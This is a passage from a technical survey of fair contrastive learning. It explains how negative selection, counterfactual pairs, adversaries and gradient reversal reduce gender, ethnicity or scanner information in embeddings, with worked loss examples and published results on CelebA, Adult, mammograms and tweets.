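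Sorting the colours into ten clusters and drawing negatives from the anchor's cluster did almost exactly as well, with an error of 64.9 and an accuracy of 85.9%. The choice of kernel mattered more than the choice between kernels and clusters, as the error ranged from 57.6 to 72.8 across four kernels. The results don't include the error of a model with no colour information, so it is hard to tell how much of that information remains. ColorMNIST is also an easy case because its colours are random and unrelated to the digits, whereas gender in photographs is correlated with many features that a task may need.

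### Learned weights

In CCL-K, the engineer has to choose the kernel in advance. Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, let the network learn the weights instead. They call their method FARE, for fairness-aware attention; it has no connection with the decision-tree method of the same name by Jovanović and colleagues. The weight of person j for anchor i is

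$$p_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q a_i)^{\top}(W_K a_j)}{\rho}\right)$$

where a_i and a_j are the two people's attribute values, W_Q and W_K are matrices that the network learns, and ρ is a temperature. Softmax makes each anchor's weights positive and gives them a sum of 1. The loss has the same form as before, with the weighted sum of negatives now equal to Σ p_ij exp f(x_i, y_j).

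Nielsen and Nguyen expect the network to put more weight on people whose attribute resembles the anchor's, but nothing in the loss pushes the weights that way. The loss falls when weight moves to negatives that look unlike the anchor, and if the encoder has learned gender, those will tend to be people of the other gender. They avoided a more extreme form of this problem by leaving out a third learned matrix, which would have let the network reach zero loss without learning anything useful.

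A second version, SparseFARE, uses a hashing scheme that usually puts people with similar attribute values in the same bucket. It allows weight only on people in the anchor's bucket or a neighbouring one. This also reduces the computation, which grows in proportion to b log b, compared with b² for FARE and b³ for CCL-K.

The restriction seems to matter. Nielsen and Nguyen trained encoders on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and then trained linear classifiers to predict the label "attractive". They treated gender and youth as sensitive attributes at the same time, and measured the equalised odds gap between the resulting four groups in percentage points:

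| Encoder | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 77.7% | 39.6 |
| CCL-K, five kernels | 69.9–71.1% | 20.8–22.4 |
| FARE | 73.7% | 23.5 |
| SparseFARE | 70.4% | 18.7 |

FARE was more accurate than CCL-K but had a larger gap than CCL-K did with any kernel. Only SparseFARE had a smaller gap than CCL-K, and its accuracy was 7.3 points below SimCLR's. Much of that loss is hard to avoid, because both attributes are strongly correlated with being labelled attractive.

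On ColorMNIST, the colour-prediction error was 68.4 with FARE and 74.0 with SparseFARE. When SparseFARE was restricted to negatives from the anchor's own bucket, which excluded three quarters of them, colour became easier to predict (the error fell to 58.2) and digit accuracy dropped. A stricter match on the attribute can therefore backfire if it leaves too few negatives.

### Adding task labels

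When negatives are chosen without task labels, some belong to the anchor's own class, so the loss pushes apart examples that a later classifier should treat alike. Choosing negatives from the anchor's own group can make this worse. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 70% of the women and 30% of the men are labeled "attractive". A random negative has the anchor's label 50% of the time, but a negative of the anchor's gender has it 58% of the time. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) corrects the contrastive loss for such false negatives. "Debiased" in the title refers to this correction, not to social bias, and an encoder trained with the method can still leak gender.

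When class labels are available, the engineer can choose negatives that differ from the anchor in class and match it in the sensitive attribute. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, built the loss FSCL (fair supervised contrastive loss) this way:

$$\ell_i=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in P(i)}\left[-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n\in N(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_n/\tau}}\right]$$

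In FSCL, the positive set P(i) contains every view of the anchor's class, as in ordinary supervised contrastive learning. The negative set N(i) contains only views from other classes that share the anchor's sensitive attribute value. If the anchor is a woman labelled attractive, the positives are men and women with that label, and the negatives are women without it. Because the positives include men, encoding gender would raise the loss by moving the anchor away from them and closer to the negatives.

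Park and colleagues found a second source of unfairness in the number of examples. If a batch contains 60 women and 20 men with the label "attractive", women supply three quarters of the positives for an anchor in that class, and most of the anchors too. The encoder learns to represent the larger group more compactly and to separate it more cleanly from the other class. Their group-wise normalisation, which turns FSCL into FSCL+, averages within each group before adding the groups together:

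$$-\sum_{c,a}\frac{1}{|G_{c,a}|}\sum_{i\in G_{c,a}}\sum_{a'}\frac{1}{|P_{a'}(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_{a'}(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

G_{c,a} is the set of anchors with class c and attribute value a, and P_{a'}(i) is the set of anchor i's positives with attribute value a'. Vertical bars around a set give its size. The 60 women and the 20 men now count equally. The standard deviation of within-group similarity across eight groups of CelebA faces fell from 0.084 with FSCL to 0.038 with FSCL+.

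Majee and Iyer (2026), in *SHASAM*, select the examples more actively. At each step, their program picks a class and an attribute value and chooses 16 varied anchors that have both. It then adds 16 positives from the same class with a different attribute value, as unlike the anchors as possible. It also adds 16 negatives from another class with the same attribute value, as similar to the anchors as possible. The equal numbers prevent a large group from dominating the batch. The program selects each set by maximising a submodular function, under which an example adds less the more examples the set already has. This discourages near-duplicates.

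Majee and Iyer's most successful loss compares each example with the sets of anchors, positives and negatives. It finds the example's highest similarity to any anchor and to any negative, takes the lower of the two, and subtracts the highest similarity to any positive. Results below zero count as zero. If an example's highest similarities are 0.8 to an anchor, 0.6 to a negative and 0.5 to a positive, it adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the loss. This falls to zero once the similarity to a positive reaches 0.6. Training therefore pushes anchors and negatives apart until a positive from the other group is closer.

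These are the CelebA results for predicting "attractive", with gaps in percentage points:

| Training loss | Gap by gender | Accuracy | Gap by gender and youth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (ordinary classifier) | 27.8 | 79.6% | 31.3 | 79.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 30.5 | 80.5% | 24.4 | 81.7% |
| FSCL | 11.5 | 79.1% | 19.9 | 79.4% |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1% | 17.0 | 77.2% |
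| SHaSaM | 5.5 | 81.3% | 14.6 | 79.5% |

For gender alone, FSCL+ removed nearly four fifths of the gap but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With four groups, it left more than two thirds of the gap. SHaSaM improved on both figures, but its selection of hard examples contributed little to fairness. Its loss gave gaps of 5.7 for gender and 9.0 for youth with randomly chosen examples, and 5.6 and 9.9 when Majee and Iyer added the selection. The selection raised accuracy by one point in the gender test. When combined with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss instead, the selection left a gender gap of 24.6.

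Park and colleagues also tried FSCL without class labels, using another view of the same photograph as the only positive. This is close to conditional contrastive learning on real faces. Same-gender negatives cut the gender gap for "attractive" by about half, from 29.4 with SimCLR to 14.8, while accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.6%. They cut the gap for "big nose" by over 60%, from 16.4 to 6.1. Adding class labels gave a smaller gap for "attractive" (11.5) but a slightly larger one for "big nose" (7.0). All these figures describe the classifier's decisions, so a probe might still recover gender from the embeddings.

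### Balanced batches

A simpler change is to sample the same number of people from each group, which engineers often do to help a minority. With ordinary negatives, this also strengthens the average incentive to encode the group, which is greatest when the groups are the same size. Balancing a 95/5 split raises that incentive from 0.20 to 0.69 nats.

Drawing negatives from the same group removes this incentive whatever the groups' proportions. The engineer can then adjust how often each group supplies a batch. If batches follow the data, a group that makes up 5% of the people supplies one batch in twenty. If each of the two groups supplies half the batches, each minority photograph appears 19 times as often as each majority one, so the encoder may start to memorise the minority's photographs.

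Face recognition tests both ideas, although the aim there is equal error rates rather than removing ethnicity from the embedding. A face recognition system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Operators set the threshold so high that false matches are rare, so fairness depends on the few pairs of strangers who look most alike. The two people in such a pair usually belong to the same demographic group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a contrastive loss to ArcFace, a standard method that pulls each photograph towards a reference vector for its person. It tries three sources of negatives: everyone else in the batch, only strangers of the anchor's ethnicity, or only the ten of those strangers most similar to the anchor.

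They trained networks of two sizes on 1.3 million photographs in which four ethnic groups were equally represented. The table shows how unequal the false-match rates are between groups, measured by a Gini coefficient that is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if all false matches fall on one group.

| Test set and network | ArcFace alone | All strangers | Same ethnicity | Ten most similar of same ethnicity |
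|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW, smaller | 0.440 | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.418 |
| BFW, larger | 0.641 | 0.377 | 0.546 | 0.344 |
| VGGFace2, smaller | 0.789 | 0.807 | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| VGGFace2, larger | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.798 |
| RFW, smaller | 0.637 | 0.697 | 0.819 | 0.577 |
| RFW, larger | 0.879 | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.637 |

Restricting negatives to the anchor's ethnicity gave mixed results, increasing inequality in two of the six tests. Using only the ten most similar strangers reduced inequality in all six, without lowering the share of true matches that the system accepted. But the improvement on VGGFace2 was small, and the RFW figures are very imprecise. They all lie within 0.001 of values spaced 2/33 apart, as they would if 11 false matches were spread over four groups of equal size. Moving one false match to another group could explain the difference between 0.637 and 0.577. The evidence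 from BFW is stronger, particularly for the larger network.

Balancing the training data had mixed effects too. Linghu and colleagues also trained the smaller ArcFace network on a larger, unbalanced collection. On BFW, the inequality of false-match rates was lower with the balanced data than with the unbalanced data (0.440 compared with 0.820), but the inequality of false non-match rates, the share of true matches that the system rejects, was higher (0.198 compared with 0.135). Because the collections also differ in size, the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing.

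## Choosing which examples are pulled together

With same-group negatives, encoding gender neither lowers nor raises the loss. Changing the positive can penalize encoding gender. If the anchor is a woman and her positive is a man who otherwise resembles her, an embedding that separates women from men moves the pair apart, which raises the loss.

Take a woman as the anchor, with one positive and two negatives, at a temperature of 0.5. Before the encoder learns gender, the positive has a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor and each negative has 0.4, so the loss is 0.85. The encoder then learns a gender feature that adds 0.2 to the similarity of two people of the same gender and subtracts 0.2 for people of different genders:

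| Positive | Negatives | Loss after learning gender |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | One woman, one man | 0.68 |
| Woman | Two women | 0.85 |
| Man | One woman, one man | 1.15 |
| Man | Two women | 1.38 |
| Man | Two men | 0.85 |

With ordinary pairs, the contrastive loss rewards a feature that encodes gender, because the positive shares the anchor's gender and some of the negatives don't. If all the negatives share that gender too, the feature doesn't affect the loss. If the positive is of the other gender, the loss penalises the feature, most strongly when the negatives share the anchor's gender. The penalty disappears if all the negatives share the positive's gender, because the feature then lowers every similarity equally.

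The penalty also depends on the anchor and the positive passing through the same network. With two separate networks, one could learn to convert women's embeddings into men's, and both could keep gender without being penalized.

No dataset contains the same person as both a man and a woman, so the engineer has to generate the other version or use a different real person as a substitute.

### Generated partners for tables

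Han, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DualFair*, generate a counterfactual copy of each row of a table. Their generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the row x into hidden variables u, and its decoder rebuilds the row from u and the sensitive attribute s. To turn a woman's record into a man's, the program keeps u, changes s and runs the decoder. The generator's training loss is

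$$L_{\text{vae}}-L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{cyc}}$$

L_vae rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps u close to a standard normal distribution. L_adv is the error of a second network that predicts s from u, so subtracting it trains the generator to make that prediction less accurate. L_cyc penalizes any difference between a record flipped twice and the original.

The program then trains the embedding network F on batches that contain only one group. For a person x with counterfactual copy x′, the contrastive part of the loss is, in outline,

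$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert+\mathrm{SWD}\big(F(X_s),\mathcal{G}\big)$$

The first term pulls each person towards their copy. The second takes the place of the usual comparison against negatives. SWD, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far the embeddings of the group X_s are from a fixed Gaussian distribution G. Since every group has the same target, the groups' embeddings should end up with the same distribution. A separate self-distillation loss preserves useful detail by keeping the embedding stable when half of a person's non-sensitive values are swapped for someone else's. DualFair needs the sensitive attribute for every training row but no task labels.

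Han and colleagues tested it on six tables. On Adult, the census data with gender as the attribute, they also removed parts of the loss. The counterfactual gap is the average change in a classifier's predicted probability between a person and their synthetic copy:

| Training | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the original table | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
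| Self-distillation only | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| DualFair without the pull towards copies | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Full DualFair | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Most of the improvement in parity came from giving the groups the same distribution. The counterfactual pairs lowered the parity gap by only about 0.01 and mainly affected the counterfactual gap. In one example, the predicted probability of a high income was 0.22 for the original record and 0.24 for its copy. When records were not pulled towards their copies, the probabilities were 0.24 and 0.45, with the higher one for the man.

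Across six tables, DualFair had the best average rank among seven fair-representation methods on each fairness measure and the second best on prediction quality. However, its AUC on Adult was the lowest in the comparison.

*Debias-CLR* (Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler generator. Its data cover 2,429 hospital stays of 1,200 heart-failure patients, with each stay represented by 2,136 numbers computed from diagnoses, procedure reports and vital signs. The method picks the half of these numbers that carry the most information about gender. To make the positive for a woman's stay, it replaces only those numbers with the men's averages. It uses SimCLR's loss and needs gender labels but no task labels. The paper also trains a second encoder in the same way for ethnicity.

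A patient built this way is not realistic. All women get positives with the same values in 1,068 positions, so the encoder learns to ignore what those positions held about each patient. This had little effect on accuracy in the one task tested, predicting whether a patient would stay longer than a week. The best classifier reached 76.0% with the original features and 76.5% with those debiased for gender.

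The evidence on bias is weaker. An association test between gender and diagnosis types gave an effect size of 0.8 before training and 0.3 after, but with only 20% of the data for training, the effect size rose from 1.2 to 1.4. As published, the test takes the cosine between embeddings of 2,136 numbers and diagnosis codes of 12 numbers, which is undefined unless another step makes them the same length. Agarwal and colleagues predicted gender from the original features with up to 70.2% accuracy, but they don't report how accurately it can be predicted from the debiased embeddings.

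### Generated partners for medical images

Hospitals often care about a different unwanted attribute, the scanner that took the image. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, generate the version of each X-ray or mammogram that another scanner would have produced. Their generator infers the details of the image that the scanner label doesn't explain, changes the label, and redraws the image while keeping those details the same.

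CF-SimCLR keeps SimCLR's loss and changes only the pairs. For each real image, it picks a scanner at random. If it picks the original scanner, it pairs the image with itself; otherwise, it pairs the image with the version generated for the chosen scanner. Both images then go through the usual crops and other augmentations. The method needs a scanner label for each image but no diagnoses.

Picking the target at random penalizes learning the attribute less than always switching does. With two equally common groups, the positive then belongs to the anchor's group half the time. In the example with one negative from each group, the average loss after learning the attribute is (0.68 + 1.15)/2 = 0.92, still above the 0.85 before learning it.

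Roschewitz and colleagues trained encoders on 223,086 mammograms from five scanners, one of which had produced about 90% of the images. They then fitted a classifier to predict the scanner from the embeddings:

| Pretraining | Balanced accuracy for scanner |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85% |
| SimCLR with generated images added as separate examples | 87% |
| CF-SimCLR | 68% |

The two methods that use generated images were trained on the same images, so the reduction comes from the pairing. But 68% is still far above the 20% expected from guessing among five scanners. The probe could also have missed scanner information in directions with little variation, because it was a logistic regression on 16 principal components of the embedding.

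The pairing helped most with rare scanners and few labels. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained linear classifiers for breast density on 2,230 labelled mammograms, CF-SimCLR raised the AUC by three percentage points on one of the rarer scanners. On mammograms from a Vietnamese collection that was not used to train the encoder or the generator, it raised the AUC by four to six points with about 560 to 1,120 labels. The differences shrank with more labels.

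Pairing images with their counterfactuals also works for encoders trained without negatives, unlike methods that select negatives. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 by taking half of the crops from the real image and half from its counterfactual, and found similar improvements. *Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combines counterfactual images with a contrastive loss on parts of the image, for tasks that require a label for every pixel.

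Roschewitz and colleagues also generated sex counterfactuals of chest X-rays, and a classifier recognised the intended sex in 77% of them. If the target sex is chosen at random, the partner looks like the other sex in about 38.5% of pairs. With equal numbers of men and women, sex then provides about 0.03 nats of information for matching a pair, compared with 0.69 for ordinary pairs. This assumes that the encoder can't detect traces of the original sex that the classifier misses.

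The new pairs reduced the gap between men and women in pneumonia detection on all three X-ray collections. With the fewest labels, the AUC for women rose by two points on PadChest, the collection used for pretraining, and by five on CheXpert. On RSNA, the gap shrank partly because performance for men fell slightly. These figures measure only the performance gap, so the embeddings could still reveal a patient's sex.

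Roschewitz and colleagues compared three generators, whose mammograms a classifier identified as coming from the intended scanner 49%, 77% and 96% of the time. Even the weakest gave results at least as good as ordinary SimCLR. Raising that rate from 77% to 96% added between 0.5 and 4 points of AUC on the rarest scanner and almost nothing on some others. All three generators preserved the rest of the image well, which matters because the encoder learns to ignore anything that differs between the two views. A generator that blurred small tumours while changing the scanner would therefore train the encoder to ignore them.

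### Swapped words and voices

In text, a sentence's partner can be the same sentence with "she" changed to "he". FairFil, a 2021 method by Cheng and colleagues for pretrained text encoders, alters such words in each training sentence and uses a contrastive loss to pull the two versions together. It requires knowing which words to swap but doesn't need task labels. Agarwal and colleagues write that it reduced bias by 30% on an association test for sentence embeddings and by 10% in sentiment classification. They also point out that clinical records contain few gendered words to swap.

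Swapping the pronoun in "she is a nurse" leaves "nurse" in both versions, and "nurse" correlates with gender. The encoder can still use the occupation to identify the positive.

For speech, the corresponding partner would be the same recording converted to a voice of the other gender. That pair would suit speech recognition, which depends on the words, but would be a poor choice for speaker verification. The converted voice no longer sounds like the same speaker, so the encoder would learn to ignore differences that help tell speakers apart.

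### Real partners from another group

An engineer can avoid generators by pairing people who already exist. Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, use the outcome label to find a partner. In Adult, a man with a high income gets a randomly chosen woman with a high income. Everyone else gets a partner with the same gender and the same outcome. The network trains on

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{BCE}}+L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

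where L_BCE is the ordinary loss for predicting the outcome and α sets its weight.

Tayebi and colleagues call one version unsupervised because it uses InfoNCE, with everyone else in the batch as negatives. But its pairs and its classification loss both use outcome labels, so it is not self-supervised in the usual sense. The supervised version takes negatives only from the other outcome class. The parity gaps below are the largest in five runs:

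| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: gap | Heritage Health: accuracy | Heritage Health: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 84.5% | 0.186 | 78.5% | 0.313 | 84.6% | 0.647 |
| Flipping only the attribute column | 84.5% | 0.164 | 78.0% | 0.066 | – | – |
| FairContrast with InfoNCE | 84.4% | 0.120 | 78.0% | 0.030 | 84.2% | 0.441 |
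| FairContrast, supervised | 84.4% | 0.026 | 78.0% | 0.010 | 84.3% | 0.414 |

The sensitive attribute is gender in Adult and age in the other two tables. Flipping only this column barely reduced the gap on Adult, probably because proxies for gender, such as marital status, stay the same. Flipping worked much better on German Credit, but that table has only 1,000 people.

Both versions of FairContrast use the same pairing rule, so the partners alone can't explain the difference between 0.120 and 0.026 on Adult. With InfoNCE, the other high earners in the batch are false negatives, which the supervised version avoids. The pairing rule also gives partners of their own gender to all the women and to the men without high incomes, about 69% of the men in Adult, which rewards the encoder for representing gender among them. Park and colleagues' loss avoids this because its positives include everyone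 in the anchor's class, whatever their gender.

Without outcome labels, an engineer could sort the embeddings into clusters and pair each woman with a man from her cluster. This works badly if the clusters already follow gender. Suppose a dataset contains 500 women and 500 men, hair length matches gender for 90% of each, and the clustering separates long hair from short:

| Cluster | Women | Men |
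|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 450 | 50 |
| Short hair | 50 | 450 |

If each person can have only one partner, each cluster has 50 pairs, and the pairs cover 200 of the 1,000 people in total. If the program reuses partners, each long-haired man serves as the positive for nine women on average. The encoder then learns to match most women to a tenth of the men, who may be unusual in other ways, such as age or occupation.

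The two examples in every pair have the same hair length, so the loss never penalises the encoder for representing this proxy for gender. Counting the men and women in each cluster before training would reveal the problem. Finer clusters may make it worse, since they can separate men and women more completely.

### When the edit changes too much or too little

The case for counterfactual pairs depends on the generator changing only the attribute. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, both face datasets. Five people judged whether each edit had correctly changed features such as facial hair and jawline and preserved the rest. A majority approved only 230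 of the CelebA edits (32%) and 144 of the LFW edits (23%). The editor also tended to remove make-up when it changed feminine features, so the researchers had to accept changes in make-up.

Another five people checked the surviving CelebA edits. By majority vote, 96.5% had the intended sex, and on average 96.0% preserved hair colour and smiling. Careful filtering can therefore produce good pairs, but a training set may need hundreds of thousands of them. Jung and colleagues trained on unfiltered edits from the same system.

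Han and colleagues tested their generator differently. They trained a classifier only on the synthetic copies of Adult, and it reached an AUC of 0.89 on real records, compared with 0.91 for one trained on the original rows. Correlations between columns were also similar in the copies and the originals. These results show that the copies are realistic and useful for the task, but not that the generator changed only gender. In the example they print, it also changed age and relationship status.

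Changes like these follow from the generator's design. If the hidden variables u must contain no information about gender, the decoder has to produce every average difference between men and women from the gender input. Suppose the men in a table are older on average. Such a generator could then add several years when it turns a woman of typical age for women into a man of typical age for men. Pairing the two records teaches the encoder to ignore some differences in age. This helps parity because age is a proxy for gender here, but it could harm a medical task that needs age.

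An edit that changes only sex has the opposite problem, because it leaves the proxies in place. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with labels and without contrastive pretraining. In one of them, counterfactual pairing, they added a penalty of the same kind as DualFair's pull towards copies:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert^2$$

Here x′ is the edited photograph and f(x) is the network's representation. They then measured how often predictions changed when they edited sex, how often they changed when they edited hair length, and the equalised odds gap in percentage points:

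| Classifier | Accuracy | Changed by editing sex | Changed by editing hair length | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 |

Pairing made the classifier much less sensitive to sex but more sensitive to hair length, and the gap between the sexes grew. The same happened on LFW, where the classifiers recognised smiles. Pairing cut the share of predictions that changed with sex from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the equalised odds gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7.

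Jung and colleagues prove a bound that fits this pattern. Let G be a feature that correlates with sex but isn't caused by it, such as hair length. If a classifier's predictions don't change with sex, and sex and the label have no other link in the causal model, then

$$\text{equalised odds gap}\le\max_{y,y'}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{g,g'}\big|P(\hat Y=y'\mid X_Y,g)-P(\hat Y=y'\mid X_Y,g')\big|\;\Big|\;Y=y\right]$$

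X_Y is the part of the image that shows the label, and g and g′ are two possible appearances of G. The bound is zero if hair length never affects the prediction, and large if it often does. When the bound is large, the gap can still be small or large.

Contrastive pretraining could produce the same shift. In the hair-length example, with ordinary pairs and mixed negatives, an encoder that already represents gender gains another 0.33 nats from hair length. If the positives switch gender but keep hair length, the encoder can no longer use gender to find the positive, and it gains 0.69 nats from hair length. Penalising gender therefore roughly doubles the gain from encoding its proxy. Jung and colleagues did not test contrastive encoders, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

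Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an ordinary classifier as a teacher. It averages the teacher's representations of the original and edited photographs,

$$t_i=\tfrac12\big(f_T(x_i)+f_T(x_i')\big)$$

and trains a new network to give both photographs a representation close to t_i. Averaging cancels much of what differs between the two versions. The teacher also depends less on hair length than a network trained with pairing alone, presumably because it can use sex directly. The remedy needs task labels to train both networks, and accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points.

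Reweighting the training examples, a standard correction that uses task and sex labels, cut the gap from 47.1 to 24.2 without generated images and kept accuracy at 95.2%. It also roughly halved the share of predictions that changed with sex, to 5.5%.

To train a contrastive encoder without task labels, an engineer could generate positives that differ in hair length as well as sex. Jung and colleagues edited hair length, but only for testing. As with same-group negatives, the engineer would first have to know which proxies matter, and each extra edit would remove information that a later task might need.

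## Adding an adversary or a penalty to the training loss

Counterfactual partners leave proxies such as hair length in place unless the engineer recognises and edits them. The engineer can instead keep ordinary pairs and add a loss term that measures how well the embedding predicts the attribute. Encoding hair length then raises the loss in proportion to how much it reveals about gender, even if nobody has identified it as a proxy.

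The most common way to measure this is an adversary, a small classifier d that predicts A from the embedding during training. The combined objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{d}\;\;L_{\text{contrastive}}(f,g)-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(f,d)$$

L_adv is the adversary's log loss. Training adjusts the adversary to lower L_adv and the encoder to raise it. The positive number λ sets the weight of L_adv relative to the contrastive loss.

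If the adversary were always the best possible classifier, its loss would be H(A) − I(h; A). H(A) does not depend on the encoder, so the encoder would in effect minimise the contrastive loss plus λ I(h; A). Qi and colleagues use the same argument to prove that, without the contrastive term, the best encoder's embeddings are independent of A.

The earlier example with equal numbers of men and women gives a rough idea of how large λ has to be. Encoding gender lowers the contrastive loss by 0.69 nats and raises the penalty by 0.69λ, so it no longer reduces the total loss once λ reaches 1. Encoding hair length that matches gender for 90% of people also lowers the contrastive loss by 0.69 nats, but it raises the penalty by only 0.37λ because hair length carries 0.37 nats about gender. For an encoder that has learned nothing else, encoding hair length therefore reduces the total loss until λ reaches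 about 1.9, and weaker proxies require a larger λ.

### Gradient reversal

Ordinary training software lowers one loss, whereas this objective needs the encoder and the adversary to move L_adv in opposite directions. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer. Their aim was to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic ones, work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. With gender as the attribute, one training step works like this:

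1. The encoder computes an embedding h for each view in the batch.
2. The projection head and the contrastive loss use h as usual. The adversary receives the same h through the reversal layer, which leaves it unchanged, and predicts gender.
3. The program computes the gradient of the adversary's loss and adjusts the adversary's weights to lower that loss.
4. As the gradient passes back towards the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies it by −λ.
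5. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the contrastive one and updates its weights.

With learning rate μ, the updates for the encoder's weights θ_f and the adversary's weights θ_d are

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{contrastive}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right),\qquad \theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_d}$$

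Suppose a woman's embedding is a single number, h = 1, and the adversary computes the probability that she is female as 1/(1 + e^(−wh)), with w = 2, which gives 0.88. The gradient of the adversary's loss is −0.24 with respect to h and −0.12 with respect to w. At a learning rate of 0.5, w rises to 2.06, which would raise the probability if h stayed the same. Ordinary training would also raise h, but the reversed gradient with λ = 1 lowers h to 0.88, closer to 0, where the probability is 0.5.

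### When the adversary fails and a new probe succeeds

An embedding can still encode gender when the adversary does no better than guessing. Suppose the adversary correctly predicts "woman" whenever h is positive, and the encoder then flips the sign of every embedding. The adversary is now wrong about everyone, but the embedding contains as much information about gender as before. The adversary then learns the new rule, the encoder changes again, and training can keep repeating this cycle.

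A weak adversary has a more permanent limitation. A linear adversary, like a linear probe, can't detect an attribute that depends on how the embedding's numbers relate to each other, so the loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave an early demonstration of the problem. They trained their encoders with labels, not contrastively, to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age, each divided into two groups of equal size. After training an encoder with an adversary, they froze it and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute.

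On the sentiment task, the adversary finished at 49.0% accuracy for race. The attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same data, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other pairings gave similar results:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
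| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the best case, the adversary removed over half of the recoverable information about race, but it removed very little about gender. The attacker had no more capacity than the adversary, so its advantage probably came from training on embeddings that had stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had removed the attributes only from its training examples, because attackers could recover them from those tweets too. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, perhaps because the encoder had seen those words too rarely to learn to hide them.

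They then tried to strengthen the adversary. More hidden units helped with gender and age but not with race on the sentiment task. Raising λ also had mixed results, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Using five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task.

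Removal therefore needs stronger adversaries, which make training harder. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes one way training becomes unstable, when a single outlier sends a very large gradient back through the reversal layer. Capping the gradient's size is a common remedy. *fairret* (2023) compares fairness penalties for tabular data, and its most stable results came from an adversary with just 32 hidden units. An adversary that small is a questionable safeguard against a better-equipped attacker.

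Speech adds another difficulty, since an accent may be obvious in a few vowels and absent elsewhere. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that standard gradient reversal treats every moment of a recording alike, and describes variants that concentrate it where the attribute is most evident. The technique is still used on new kinds of model. For example, *ROMPAR* (2026) trains a large generative speech recogniser while subtracting age, dialect and gender losses, whose weights change during training.

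### SoFCLR

Combining an adversary with a contrastive loss creates an estimation problem. Qi and colleagues use a global contrastive loss, which compares each anchor with every other image in the dataset. This loss contains the logarithm of an average over all those images, which is hard to estimate accurately from a small batch.

Suppose half of an anchor's possible negatives contribute 1 to the average and half contribute 9. The true average is 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. A program that draws one negative at a time gets ln 1 = 0 half the time and ln 9 = 2.20 the other half, which averages 1.10. With two negatives at a time, the average logarithm is 1.35. The program therefore follows the gradient of a different loss from the intended one, and the difference shrinks only with larger batches, not with more of them.

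Their algorithm, SoFCLR, stores a running estimate u_i of the average for each training image i. Whenever the image appears in a batch, the program updates

$$u_i\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,u_i+\gamma\,\hat g_i$$

where ĝ_i is the batch's own estimate and γ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient then uses u_i, which draws on many past batches, in place of ĝ_i. The adversary needs gender labels for only some of the images, and here 5% had them.

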